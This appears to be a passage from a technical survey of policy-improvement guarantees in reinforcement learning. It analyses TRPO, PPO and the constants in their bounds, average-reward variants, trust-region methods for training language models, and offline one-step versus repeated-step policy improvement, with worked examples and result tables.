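$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge L_\mu(\pi) - \frac{4\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}^2.$$

Here $A_{\max} = \max_{s,a}|A^\mu(s,a)|$ is the largest absolute advantage of any single action, and $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$ is the total variation distance between the two policies in the state where they differ most.

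The quadratic version follows from the linear one by replacing the average total variation with the maximum and then bounding $\varepsilon_\pi$. Since $\mu$'s own expected advantage is zero, $A^\mu(s,\pi)$ comes entirely from the probability that $\pi$ moves between actions. Moving a probability of $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$ from the worst action to the best changes the expected advantage by at most $2A_{\max}\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$. This bound adds the second factor of total variation and turns the constant 2 into a 4. Both steps can only increase the penalty, so the linear version is never weaker. Its penalty is also second order in the change of policy, because $\varepsilon_\pi$ shrinks along with the total variation as $\pi$ approaches $\mu$.

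In one of their two proofs, Schulman and colleagues make the idea of two departures precise by running both policies with the same random seed, so that in each state they choose different actions with probability at most $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$. Until their actions first differ, the policies are in the same state and the surrogate makes no error. The probability that their actions have differed before time $t$ is at most $1-(1-\mathrm{TV}_{\max})^t$, and once they have, the expected advantages along the two paths can differ by up to $4A_{\max}\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$. Multiplying these two bounds and summing over discounted time steps gives the penalty.

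Papers often write $\varepsilon$ for both $\varepsilon_\pi$ and $A_{\max}$, which makes the bounds easy to misquote. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states the squared version with $A_{\max}$ but with a 2 instead of the 4, which makes the bound false.

A small MDP with $\gamma = 0.9$ shows why. In state $x$, $\mu$ takes a good action (reward 1) and a bad one (reward $-1$) with probability 1% each, and otherwise a neutral one (reward 0). The good action leads to state $y$, and the other two stay in $x$. In $y$, the actions have the same rewards and probabilities, but all three stay in $y$. The new policy moves the bad action's 1% to the good action in $x$, and the good action's 1% to the bad action in $y$, so its total variation distance from $\mu$ is 0.01 in both states. Starting from $x$, the surrogate overstates the improvement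 by 0.028. The bound allows for an error of 0.036 with a constant of 4, but only 0.018 with a constant of 2.

With KL divergence, however, 4 and 2 are both correct constants. Pinsker's inequality reduces the constant in front of the largest KL divergence from 4 to 2, as in *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (2023). Schulman and colleagues used the weaker inequality $\mathrm{TV}^2 \le \mathrm{KL}$ and kept the 4. The table applies the different versions of the bound to the candidate $\pi$.

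| Version | Constant | Advantage | Distance | Lower bound for $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues | 2 | $\varepsilon_\pi = 1.40$ | average TV, 0.0863 | −21.4 |
| Schulman and colleagues | 4 | $A_{\max} = 1.8$ | squared maximum TV, 0.64 | −414 |
| The same with Pinsker's inequality | 2 | $A_{\max} = 1.8$ | maximum KL, 1.76 | −569 |

### What the theory certifies for a mixture

Kakade and Langford proved the ancestor of these bounds for the mixtures that conservative policy iteration uses. In the present notation it is

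$$J(\pi_\alpha) - J(\mu) \ge \alpha L_\mu(\pi) - \frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_\pi\,\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma(1-\alpha)\big)}.$$

With the example's numbers, the right-hand side is $0.37\alpha - 25.2\alpha^2/(0.1+0.9\alpha)$. It is positive only for $\alpha$ below about 0.0015, and the largest gain it guarantees is about 0.00014. The true curve is positive for $\alpha$ up to 0.37 and peaks at a gain of 0.034, both about 250 times as large.

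This factor is the product of three others. For $\alpha$ near zero, the penalty is about $252\alpha^2$ and the true error is $1.008\alpha^2$, a ratio of 250. A factor of 100 comes from $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which allows for departures and losses that continue long after the example's episodes have ended. A factor of 2 allows for the expected advantage to swing from $+\varepsilon_\pi$ to $-\varepsilon_\pi$. The remaining 1.25 is there because the bound counts every decision drawn from $\pi$ as a departure, although in $s_0$ one in five could coincide with $\mu$'s.

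Some MDPs attain the bound, so better algebra would not remove the problem for every MDP. Kakade and Langford mention a two-state example that attains it for all $\alpha$ but don't give the example, though one is easy to build. Suppose that $\mu$ always stays in state $x$ and earns nothing. In $x$, the target policy $\pi$ takes an action that earns $\varepsilon_\pi$ and moves permanently to $y$. In $y$, $\mu$ would earn nothing, and $\pi$ loses $\varepsilon_\pi$ at every step. The mixture therefore gains reward once, then keeps losing it in $y$. A log from $\mu$ would contain no visits to $y$.

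*Safe Policy Iteration*, by Pirotta and others (2013), gives a tighter variant. It replaces the largest expected advantage with the spread of expected advantages between states, and it accounts for how much the target policy differs from the old one. In the example, the spread is $0.496 + 1.40 = 1.896$ and the largest total variation between the two policies is 0.8. These changes reduce the penalty to about $137\alpha^2$ and raise the certified gain to 0.00025, still less than 1% of the available gain.

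### Trust regions in practice

In theory, one could choose each new policy by maximising a lower bound of this kind. Every version is zero at $\pi = \mu$, so its maximum is at least zero and the return can never fall. Schulman and colleagues prove that this procedure improves the policy monotonically if the advantages are exact, but they do not recommend using it, because the penalty is so large that the steps would be tiny. TRPO instead solves

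$$\max_\pi\; L_\mu(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big] \le \kappa,$$

with the trust-region radius $\kappa$ set by hand. The set of policies that satisfy the constraint is the *trust region*.

This departs from the theorem in several ways. It replaces the penalty with a hard limit. The limit applies to the average KL divergence because constraining every state separately would be impractical. The policy may therefore change drastically in a state that $\mu$ rarely visits. The analysis also ignores errors in the estimated advantages.

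Schulman and colleagues could test the second change only on cart-pole, a small task in which a cart balances a pole. Learning there was somewhat slower when they limited the maximum divergence instead of the average, but the results were broadly similar. On simulated robots, TRPO with $\kappa = 0.01$ learned to swim, hop and walk, whereas a comparable method with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forwards. TRPO also checks each step before accepting it, and without this check it occasionally took a step that ruined the policy.

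The average constraint still comes with a guarantee, though a weak one. The old policy satisfies the constraint and has a surrogate of zero, so the policy that TRPO's optimisation selects has a surrogate of at least zero. Any loss must therefore come from the penalty, and Pinsker's inequality turns the limit on KL into a limit on total variation. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses this argument for TRPO, and Achiam and colleagues give the result as

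$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With the robot experiments' settings, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, this bound allows a loss of up to 1,400 times $\varepsilon_\pi$. It limits how much worse the new policy can be but doesn't guarantee an improvement.

TRPO presumably worked because real problems are seldom as bad as the worst case. For the example's mixtures, a limit of $\kappa = 0.01$, averaged over the two decision states, allows a share of about 0.06. The true gain at that share is 0.019, more than a hundred times the gain that Kakade and Langford's bound can certify. But the radius alone doesn't show when the new policy becomes worse than $\mu$. If $\kappa$ were large enough to allow $\alpha = 0.5$, the resulting policy would be worse than $\mu$ even though its surrogate would be $+0.185$.

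TRPO also collects new data after every update, between 50,000 and a million simulated steps in the robot experiments, so a bad update soon shows up in the returns. An offline method has only the one set of states from $\mu$. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) studies a single improvement step in this setting.

### Clipping the action ratio

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in 2017, drops the constraint and changes the objective instead. Write $\rho$ for the action ratio of a logged action. With the common clipping range of 0.2, PPO maximises the average of

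$$\min\big(\rho\,A^\mu(s,a),\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A^\mu(s,a)\big),$$

where the clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearer end of it. For an action with a positive advantage, the policy gains nothing by raising the ratio above 1.2. For one with a negative advantage, it gains nothing by lowering the ratio below 0.8. The minimum ensures that a ratio that has moved in the harmful direction still counts in full.

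In the example, PPO's clipping limits how much $\pi$ gains from choosing $b$ nine times as often as $\mu$, but leaves the full penalty for choosing $d$ eight times as often. With the same state weights as the surrogate, the clipped objective is about $-0.10$ for $\pi$ and zero for $\mu$, so it ranks the two policies correctly, unlike the surrogate. But it still uses $\mu$'s states, so states that $\mu$ never reaches don't affect it.

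Even with clipping, the new policy can move more than 20% away from the old one. At $s_0$, raising the probability of $b$ stops increasing $b$'s term in the objective at 0.12, but $a$ has a negative advantage, so lowering its probability still increases the objective until it reaches 0.72. By then $b$ has a probability of 0.28 and a ratio of 2.8. The objective is flat from that point, so always choosing $b$ gets the same score as choosing it 28% of the time.

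*EPIC* (2026) makes the general point with two actions that the old policy chooses equally often. Once both terms have reached their plateaus, the KL divergence can grow without limit without changing the objective. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) proved that with three or more actions, the divergence can be infinite even if the logged action's ratio stays within the range, because another action's probability can fall to zero.

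The logged action's ratio also doesn't reliably stay within the clipping range. Clipping removes a sample's own gradient, but the policy's parameters are shared, so gradients from other samples can push the ratio further out. Across benchmark tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the overall gradient met their condition for pushing the ratio further out in 25% to 45% of cases. They observed ratios above 4 on almost all the tasks, although the nominal limit was 1.2. They propose penalising movement past the limit and triggering that penalty by KL divergence instead of the ratio.

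*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) points out that the underlying theorem needs only total variation, so an infinite KL divergence would not by itself invalidate the guarantee. Total variation is half the average of $|\rho - 1|$ over $\mu$'s actions, so it could not exceed 0.1 if every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2. However, PPO computes the ratio for only one sampled action at a time.

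Qi and colleagues describe PPO's clipping test as a single-sample estimate of total variation. They consider it a poor estimate for language models, which choose each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of many thousands. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, even though only about 1% of the probability has moved. PPO does not clip a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, because the ratio is 0.81, even though 19% of the probability has moved. They replace the test with a direct estimate of the divergence and report faster and more stable training. Newer methods such as *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still start from TRPO's bound and surrogate.

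Limiting the ratios of all actions in all states does guarantee improvement under idealised conditions. For finite problems, *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) proves that repeatedly maximising the surrogate improves the policy monotonically and converges to the optimal value if every ratio stays between $2-C$ and $C$, for some $C$ between 1 and 2. The limits prevent a loss, whatever their size, because they apply to each state separately. The best allowed choice in a state therefore never has a negative expected advantage, and the classical policy improvement theorem applies in every state the new policy visits. The guarantee requires exact advantages, sampling that reaches every state, and the freedom to change the policy in one state without changing it in another.

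## How the error bound grows with the horizon

The *horizon* of a decision problem is the number of steps over which rewards count. It is $T$ in a task that ends after $T$ steps, and roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ with discounting, which is 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The trust-region penalties grow with the square of the horizon because a longer horizon gives the two policies more steps in which to diverge and more steps afterwards in which to lose reward.

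If the policies' action distributions are at most a total variation distance $\alpha$ apart in every state, the same-seed argument of Schulman and colleagues limits the surrogate's error at step $t$ to the order of $t\alpha^2$. The chance that the paths have already separated contributes $t\alpha$, and the difference in expected advantages afterwards contributes the other $\alpha$. Adding up the steps gives one of two sums:

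$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} t = \frac{T(T-1)}{2}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,t = \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The true loss can grow quadratically with the horizon. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 at the end, or 0 if the policy has slipped at least twice. The behaviour policy $\mu$ almost never slips, and the new policy $\pi$ slips with probability 0.0001 at each step. A single slip does no harm if $\mu$ takes over afterwards, so the surrogate predicts no change in return. The true loss is the probability of two or more slips, which is about 0.00005 over 100 steps and 0.0047 over 1,000, almost a hundred times as large for a task ten times as long. At 10,000 steps the loss is 0.26 and its growth has slowed, because it can't exceed 1, although the bounds can unless they are capped.

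### Long-run average reward

Some processes, such as a queue or a walking robot, have no natural end, and what matters is the average reward per step, $\bar J(\pi)$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$ approaches $\bar J(\pi)$, so one might hope to get a bound for the average by taking the same limit in the discounted bound. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, show that this fails. After multiplication by $1-\gamma$, the penalty of Achiam and colleagues is still

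$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\mu(\cdot\mid s))\big],$$

which goes to infinity while the true difference stays finite. The bound of Schulman and colleagues fails in the same way.

Zhang and Ross therefore start again from an average-reward version of the performance-difference lemma:

$$\bar J(\pi) - \bar J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\bar A^\mu(s,a)\big].$$

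Here $d^\pi$ is the share of time that $\pi$ spends in each state in the long run, and $\bar A^\mu$ is the advantage computed after subtracting $\mu$'s average reward from every reward. To limit how far $d^\pi$ can be from $d^\mu$, they use *Kemeny's constant* $\kappa$. This is the expected number of steps a policy needs to reach a target state drawn at random from its own long-run distribution, and it is the same from every starting state. With $\kappa^*$ for the largest such constant over all policies, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ now the largest expected value of $\bar A^\mu$ in any state, their two lemmas combine into

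$$\bar J(\pi) - \bar J(\mu) \ge \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\bar A^\mu(s,a)\big] - 2(\kappa^*-1)\,\varepsilon_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\mu(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

The factor $\kappa^*-1$ replaces the $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in the discounted bound. Discounting gives later steps less weight, so a deviation matters for about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Without discounting, it matters until the process mixes, meaning that its state distribution almost no longer depends on its earlier state.

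A two-state process shows that the dependence on mixing is real. Suppose $\mu$ switches state with probability 0.01 at each step, so it spends half its time in each. The new policy raises the probability of leaving the first state to 0.011. Averaged over $\mu$'s states, the total variation between the policies is only 0.0005, but the share of time in the second state rises from 50% to 52.4%. This shift is 47.6 times the change in the policy, a ratio exactly equal to $\kappa-1$ for the new policy.

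But the theorem uses the worst constant over all policies. If the process allows a policy that never switches, $\kappa^*$ is infinite and the bound again gives no information. Zhang and Ross exclude this case by assuming that every policy can reach every state from every other. Recent work still relies on similar assumptions. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) uses one mixing time for all policies, and its general proof that this time exists does not show how to compute it. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) instead penalises policies for departing from a reference policy that is known to mix, so that the learned policies retain some of its mixing.

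In large problems $\kappa^*$ is impractical to compute, so Zhang and Ross use a version of TRPO that optimises average reward. It did significantly better than discounted TRPO on the hardest simulated-robot tasks.

### Language models and stale rollouts

A language model writes a response one token at a time. The state is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, and a reward $R(y)$ arrives when the response $y$ is complete. The reward is usually not discounted, so the horizon is the length of the response, often thousands of tokens.

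Training compares two policies even when developers intend only one, because one program generates the responses, called *rollouts*, and another updates the model. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons the two disagree. The programs add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, a rounding difference can select another sub-network and cut a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001. The rollouts may also come from an older version of the model. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared rollouts one version old with rollouts eight versions old. A benchmark score stayed near 0.30 with the fresher rollouts, but with the staler ones it peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14.

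Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the responses, $\pi$ the one in training, and $\rho_t$ the action ratio of token $t$. The product of all the ratios reweights a whole response, so

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t - 1\Big)\Big].$$

Changing one factor at a time turns the product into a sum:

$$\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T - 1 = (\rho_1-1)\,\rho_2\cdots\rho_T + (\rho_2-1)\,\rho_3\cdots\rho_T + \dots + (\rho_T-1).$$

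This is the mirrored form of the performance-difference lemma, with prefixes from $\mu$ and continuations from $\pi$. (Telescoping in the other order would leave the prefix ratios instead.) Replacing the product of later ratios by 1 gives the undiscounted surrogate $L'$, and the rest is an exact error term $\Delta$:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu) = L' - \Delta,$$

$$L' = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big], \qquad \Delta = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big(1-\prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big)\Big].$$

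Qi and colleagues bound $\Delta$ by treating its two factors separately. Under $\mu$, the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ at a given prefix is twice the total variation between the two next-token distributions. The average of the other factor's absolute value is twice the total variation between the two distributions over the rest of the response, which is at most $(T-t)\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$. If no reward exceeds $\xi$ in absolute value, summing over $t$ gives

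$$J(\pi)-J(\mu) \ge L' - 2\xi\,T(T-1)\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}^2.$$

But total variation can never exceed 1, however long the rest of the response is. Using that limit for the second factor gives a bound without $T^2$:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu) \ge L' - 4\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{TV}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\mu(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big].$$

The second bound can never certify an improvement, although Qi and colleagues recommend it for long responses and Yang and colleagues build their method on it. By the same averaging, $L'$ is at most $2\xi$ times the expected sum of total variations, so subtracting $4\xi$ times that sum always leaves zero or less. A simpler bound is tighter. The two returns differ by at most $2\xi$ times the total variation between the policies' distributions over whole responses, and that distance is at most the same sum.

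The quadratic bound can certify an improvement only for tiny updates. Since $L'$ is at most $2\xi T\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$, it can exceed the penalty only if $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$ is below $1/(T-1)$. For a response of 4,096 tokens, the next-token distributions must be less than 0.00025 apart in total variation at every prefix.

### Tighter bounds that are still too large

Li and colleagues looked for a bound between these two. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, responses of 4,096 tokens, and a KL divergence of at most $10^{-4}$ at any token and 0.01 in total over a response. Each of their bounds multiplies the largest possible expected advantage by the shift in the distribution of prefixes, and they differ mainly in how they limit that shift. The last column of the table also uses direct values for total variation, which are 0.005 at the worst token and 0.05 between whole responses.

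| Limit on the shift in prefixes | Growth with $T$ | Error bound from KL | Error bound with TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the worst-case TV at earlier tokens | $T^2$ | 1,677 | 839 |
| The same sum, capped at 1 | $T$ for long responses | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker's inequality applied to the accumulated KL | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Divergence between whole responses | $T$ | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The third row gives a tighter bound than the first because KL divergence adds up along a response and Pinsker's inequality then takes a square root, so the bound on the shift grows with $\sqrt{t}$ instead of $t$. The last row is tighter still because it assumes that most tokens hardly change. If every token had the maximum divergence of $10^{-4}$, the total divergence would be 0.41 instead of 0.01.

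Li and colleagues call the figure of 1,677 vacuous because the maximum reward is 1, and they present their own results as the first non-vacuous guarantees of improvement for long responses. The new bounds are about 205 times smaller than the classical one within either column, but at 8.2 and 4.1 they are still vacuous by that standard. The table's inputs already imply a much tighter limit, because if the distributions over whole responses are 0.05 apart and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the returns cannot differ by more than 0.05. To certify an improvement with the bound of 4.1, the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1, although no gain above 0.05 is possible. With the total KL held at 0.01, the KL version falls below 1 only when the worst token's divergence is below about $1.5\times10^{-6}$.

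### Masking whole responses

All the bounds in the table depend on the divergence at the worst token, and Li and colleagues prove that no limit on the total KL divergence controls that value. For example, if $\mu$ reaches a prefix with probability $p$, and the policies have a KL divergence of 1 there and agree everywhere else, then the maximum is 1 for every $p$, while the expected total is $p$ and can be as small as we like.

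The proof is correct, but it implies little about the return. In this example, the policies reach the odd prefix equally often, so their returns differ by at most $p$. More generally, by Pinsker's inequality, a total KL divergence of 0.01 limits the change in return to 0.07, however much the policies differ at the worst token. A small total therefore protects against a large loss. The maximum matters only for proving that the surrogate is accurate enough to show a gain.

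Trust Region Masking, the method of Li and colleagues, computes the KL divergence at every token of a response and drops the whole response from the update if the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. Dropping only that token would change the gradient but leave the two policies as far apart as before, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the same is true of dropping the whole response. Their guarantee holds only if the divergence stays within the threshold at every prefix the policies can reach, in which case the mask removes nothing.

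They see two remaining uses for the mask: removing unreliable gradients and testing the assumption through the acceptance rate. They recommend keeping that rate above 70%, although strictly a single rejected response refutes the assumption.

They also offer a guarantee that does not need the assumption. It takes the surrogate on accepted responses and subtracts three terms: the surrogate's error bound, the rejection rate, and the total variation between whole responses. It cannot certify an improvement either. The surrogate minus its error bound is at most the true gain on accepted responses, which is at most the total variation, so subtracting the total variation and the rejection rate leaves at most zero.

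In experiments on mathematical reasoning with an 8-billion-parameter model, masking kept training stable, whereas PPO's clipping made the instability worse. The threshold was a KL divergence of 0.05, which is 500 times the value in the table. A looser limit of 0.1 on the largest per-token divergence failed, as did a limit of 0.002 on the average, but the two together worked. The mask rejects long responses more often because they have more tokens that could exceed the limit. If each token did so independently with probability 0.0001, the mask would reject about a third of responses with 4,096 tokens and four fifths of those with 16,384.

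### Limits for individual tokens

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), the algorithm of Qi and colleagues, blocks updates token by token, as PPO does, but measures how much probability moves. Its simplest version uses $|\pi(a\mid s)-\mu(a\mid s)|$ for the sampled token, which never exceeds the true total variation. DPPO therefore allows a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, which PPO clips. At a threshold of 0.15, it blocks a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which PPO allows. Most of the large experiments used a threshold of 0.2, at which DPPO allows that fall too.

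To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach perfect accuracy. DPPO did, while methods without a trust region collapsed despite a very low learning rate. DPPO also collapsed when they measured the divergence from a recomputed version of the old policy instead of the version that had generated the responses, because the programs used for generation and recomputation differed numerically.

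They traced the collapse to at most 0.5% of the updates, those that cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 after an unsuccessful response. Blocking only these updates stabilised an otherwise unconstrained method. In that experiment, a few very large changes seem to have done more harm than the slow accumulation of small ones that the $T^2$ term describes.

The choice of divergence may also matter. In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, a KL-based measure weighted by the token's old probability produced average scores 50% higher in mathematics and 14% higher in coding than the standard ratio test did.

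DPPO applies the same threshold at every position, although an early change can affect many more tokens than a late one. In the proof of the quadratic bound, a change at token $t$ carries the factor $T-t$, the number of tokens still to come. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use this in a method called CPPO. Write $D_t$ for the total variation at token $t$. CPPO allows an update that moves the token's ratio further from 1 only if

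$$w_t D_t \le \min\Big(\tau,\;\tau+\sum_{j<t}w_j(b-D_j)\Big).$$

The weight $w_t$ falls steadily from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last, so the threshold $\tau$ is strictest at the start. The limit is $\tau$ while the weighted average divergence of the earlier tokens stays below $b$, and it tightens once that average exceeds $b$. The settings for one model were $\tau = 0.15$ and $b = 0.015$.

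If the policies satisfied these limits on every response, the budget would replace one of the two total-variation factors in the quadratic bound. The penalty would then be one-eighth of the penalty under DPPO's threshold, but it would still be about 360,000 for a response of 8,000 tokens and rewards of at most 1. The weights also match the theory only loosely, because $T-t$ falls to zero by the last token while the threshold rises by only a quarter.

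The measured gains are more persuasive. Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models and tested them on three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GRPO is the version of PPO's ratio clipping commonly used for language models.

| Model | GRPO | Trust Region Masking, worst token | Trust Region Masking, average | DPPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
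| 1.7B | 27.91 | 25.21 | 26.87 | 28.19 | 31.88 |
| 1.7B-Base | 8.89 | 9.72 | 11.70 | 10.90 | 12.78 |
| 8B-Base | 23.96 | 26.73 | 27.98 | 28.89 | 31.11 |
| 30B-A3B-Base | 38.19 | 20.27 | 48.96 | 49.23 | 54.79 |

DPPO and CPPO used the same measure of divergence and the same basic threshold, so the difference between them comes from the position weights and the budget, each of which helped on its own. When Mao and colleagues shuffled the same thresholds among positions, the scores fell, which supports the idea that early tokens need tighter limits. The largest gain over DPPO came on the largest model, which also had the longest responses. Masking on the worst token did badly on that model, perhaps because it rejects so many long responses.

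These scores somewhat overstate every method's performance, because each is the best the method reached on the test problems during training. All the methods also generate new responses every few gradient steps, so $\pi$ has little time to move away from $\mu$ before $\mu$ is updated.

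## Using the surrogate on a fixed dataset

TRPO and PPO collect fresh data after each step, so every step starts from the policy that generated the latest data. With a fixed log, only the first step starts from the policy that generated the data, $\mu$. The lower bounds cover a step from $\mu$ to some policy $\pi_1$, but a second step would need the states that $\pi_1$ visits and the advantages $A^{\pi_1}$, which the log does not record.

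The surrogate's gradient matches the true return's gradient at $\mu$, but not at $\pi_1$ if we estimate $A^{\pi_1}$ with an off-policy critic and keep averaging over the logged states. The true gradient at $\pi_1$ weights states by $d^{\pi_1}$, while the logged states follow $d^\mu$, so even a perfect critic wouldn't remove the mismatch.

In the two-state example, suppose the first step has produced a policy $\pi_1$ that chooses $b$ in $s_0$ and $c$ in $s_1$, each with probability 0.9. Its return is 1.558. Suppose the next step adds a small $\varepsilon$ to the probability of $b$ and takes $\varepsilon$ from the probability of $c$, as could happen in a network where the two states share parameters. The first change gains $0.62\varepsilon$, and the second loses $2\varepsilon$ multiplied by the weight of $s_1$. With the logged weight of 0.09, the predicted gain is $0.44\varepsilon$, but with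 $\pi_1$'s own weight of 0.81, the return falls by $1.00\varepsilon$. A smaller step does not help, because the predicted change has the wrong sign at every step size. The predicted gain would have been correct to first order if the same change had been made to $\mu$.

### Stopping after one step

Brandfonbrener and colleagues stop after one policy improvement step. They estimate $\mu$ by imitating the logged actions, fit $Q^\mu$ to the logged transitions, and improve the policy while keeping it near $\mu$. The critic therefore only has to evaluate the policy that produced the data. One version of the improvement step maximises $Q^\mu$ minus a KL penalty. Another samples several actions from the estimated $\mu$ and takes the one with the highest $Q^\mu$.

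The experiments use D4RL, a benchmark of logged data, much of it from simulated robots. A random policy scores about 0 on it and an expert about 100. The table gives each method's score with the KL penalty, averaged over three robots. The multi-step method refits the critic to the new policy and then improves the policy again, for five rounds. The iterative method alternates between small updates to the critic and the policy, as most offline algorithms do.

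| Source of the log | One step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partly trained policy | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| The same, mixed with expert data | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| A random policy | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trace the failures of repeated evaluation to two causes, the first of which is distribution shift. They trained new critics on held-out data to evaluate policies saved during training, and the critics' errors tended to be larger for policies further from $\mu$. A strong penalty kept the errors small, but it also kept the policy so close to $\mu$ that $Q^\mu$ was about as useful as a new critic.

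The second cause is that every round reuses the same data. If the data cause the critic's estimates for certain actions to be off by fixed amounts, these errors act like extra rewards, and the estimated value of a policy is its true value plus the errors it collects along its path. Each improvement step moves the policy towards actions with positive errors, and the next evaluation step passes the inflated values back to earlier states. In the experiments, the critics used in training overestimated values, while critics trained on independent data did not show the same bias.

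Repeated evaluation can still be worth the risk, because $Q^\mu$ values actions as if $\mu$'s later mistakes will continue. If $\mu$ chose $c$ only 10% of the time in the two-state example, $Q^\mu$ would value action $b$ at 0.18. A greedy one-step method would then choose $a$ and earn 1. A second evaluation would use the improved policy, which chooses $c$, and raise the value of $b$ to 1.8, so the next greedy step would find the best policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a small grid world with the same feature. One step often did better than several when 20% of the behaviour policy's decisions were optimal and the rest were random. When they replaced the optimal decisions with the worst ones, several steps did much better, partly because the log then covered the bad states more thoroughly.

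The lower bound of Achiam and colleagues applies to a single step from $\mu$, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues know of no similar guarantee for methods that take repeated steps. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues replace the bound's large penalty coefficient with a smaller, tuned one, so the bound motivates their algorithm but doesn't guarantee the performance of the resulting policy. They tuned the coefficient by running policies in the simulator, which someone with only logged data cannot do.

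### Repeated clipped steps

Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization (BPPO) applies PPO's clipped objective to a fixed log and takes many steps. Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization*, start from a cloned policy $\hat\mu$, an imitation of the log, and derive a bound for a step from any later policy $\pi_k$ to a new policy $\pi$. With the constants and the largest advantage collected in $C$, it has the form

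$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_k)\ge \hat L_k(\pi)-C\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}(\pi,\pi_k)\Big(\overline{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi_k)+\overline{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_k,\hat\mu)+\mathbb{E}\big[1-\hat\mu(a\mid s)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\hat L_k$ averages the advantages of $\pi_k$ over logged states, and a bar marks an average over states. (The constant printed in the paper is too small, because it omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the limit on how far visited states can shift.)

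The first term in the brackets is the usual one from the online bounds. The second is new and measures how far earlier steps have moved from the cloned policy, which matters because the logged states stand in for those of both $\pi$ and $\pi_k$. The third allows for a mismatch between the log and the cloned policy. It is crude because it stays positive even for a perfect clone of any stochastic policy, and it leaves out chance variation in the logged starting states and transitions.

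Zhuang and colleagues treat the two added terms as constants because neither depends on $\pi$, and conclude that the log can be used to keep improving $\pi_k$ monotonically. This doesn't follow, because both terms multiply $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}(\pi,\pi_k)$. The penalty and the predicted gain therefore both shrink in proportion to the step, so a smaller step need not make the gain exceed the penalty. In the two-state example at the start of this section, the return falls for every step size, even with exact advantages.

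The algorithm is more conservative than this conclusion. It narrows the clipping range during training, which in two tests kept the action ratio between the final policy and $\hat\mu$ within the original range. It also works better when it uses the advantages of $\mu$ throughout instead of re-estimating them for each $\pi_k$. Every step is then an ascent step on the original surrogate $L_\mu$, apart from the clipping, so the relevant guarantee is the ordinary one for a single step from $\mu$ to the final policy, with a penalty for the whole distance between them.

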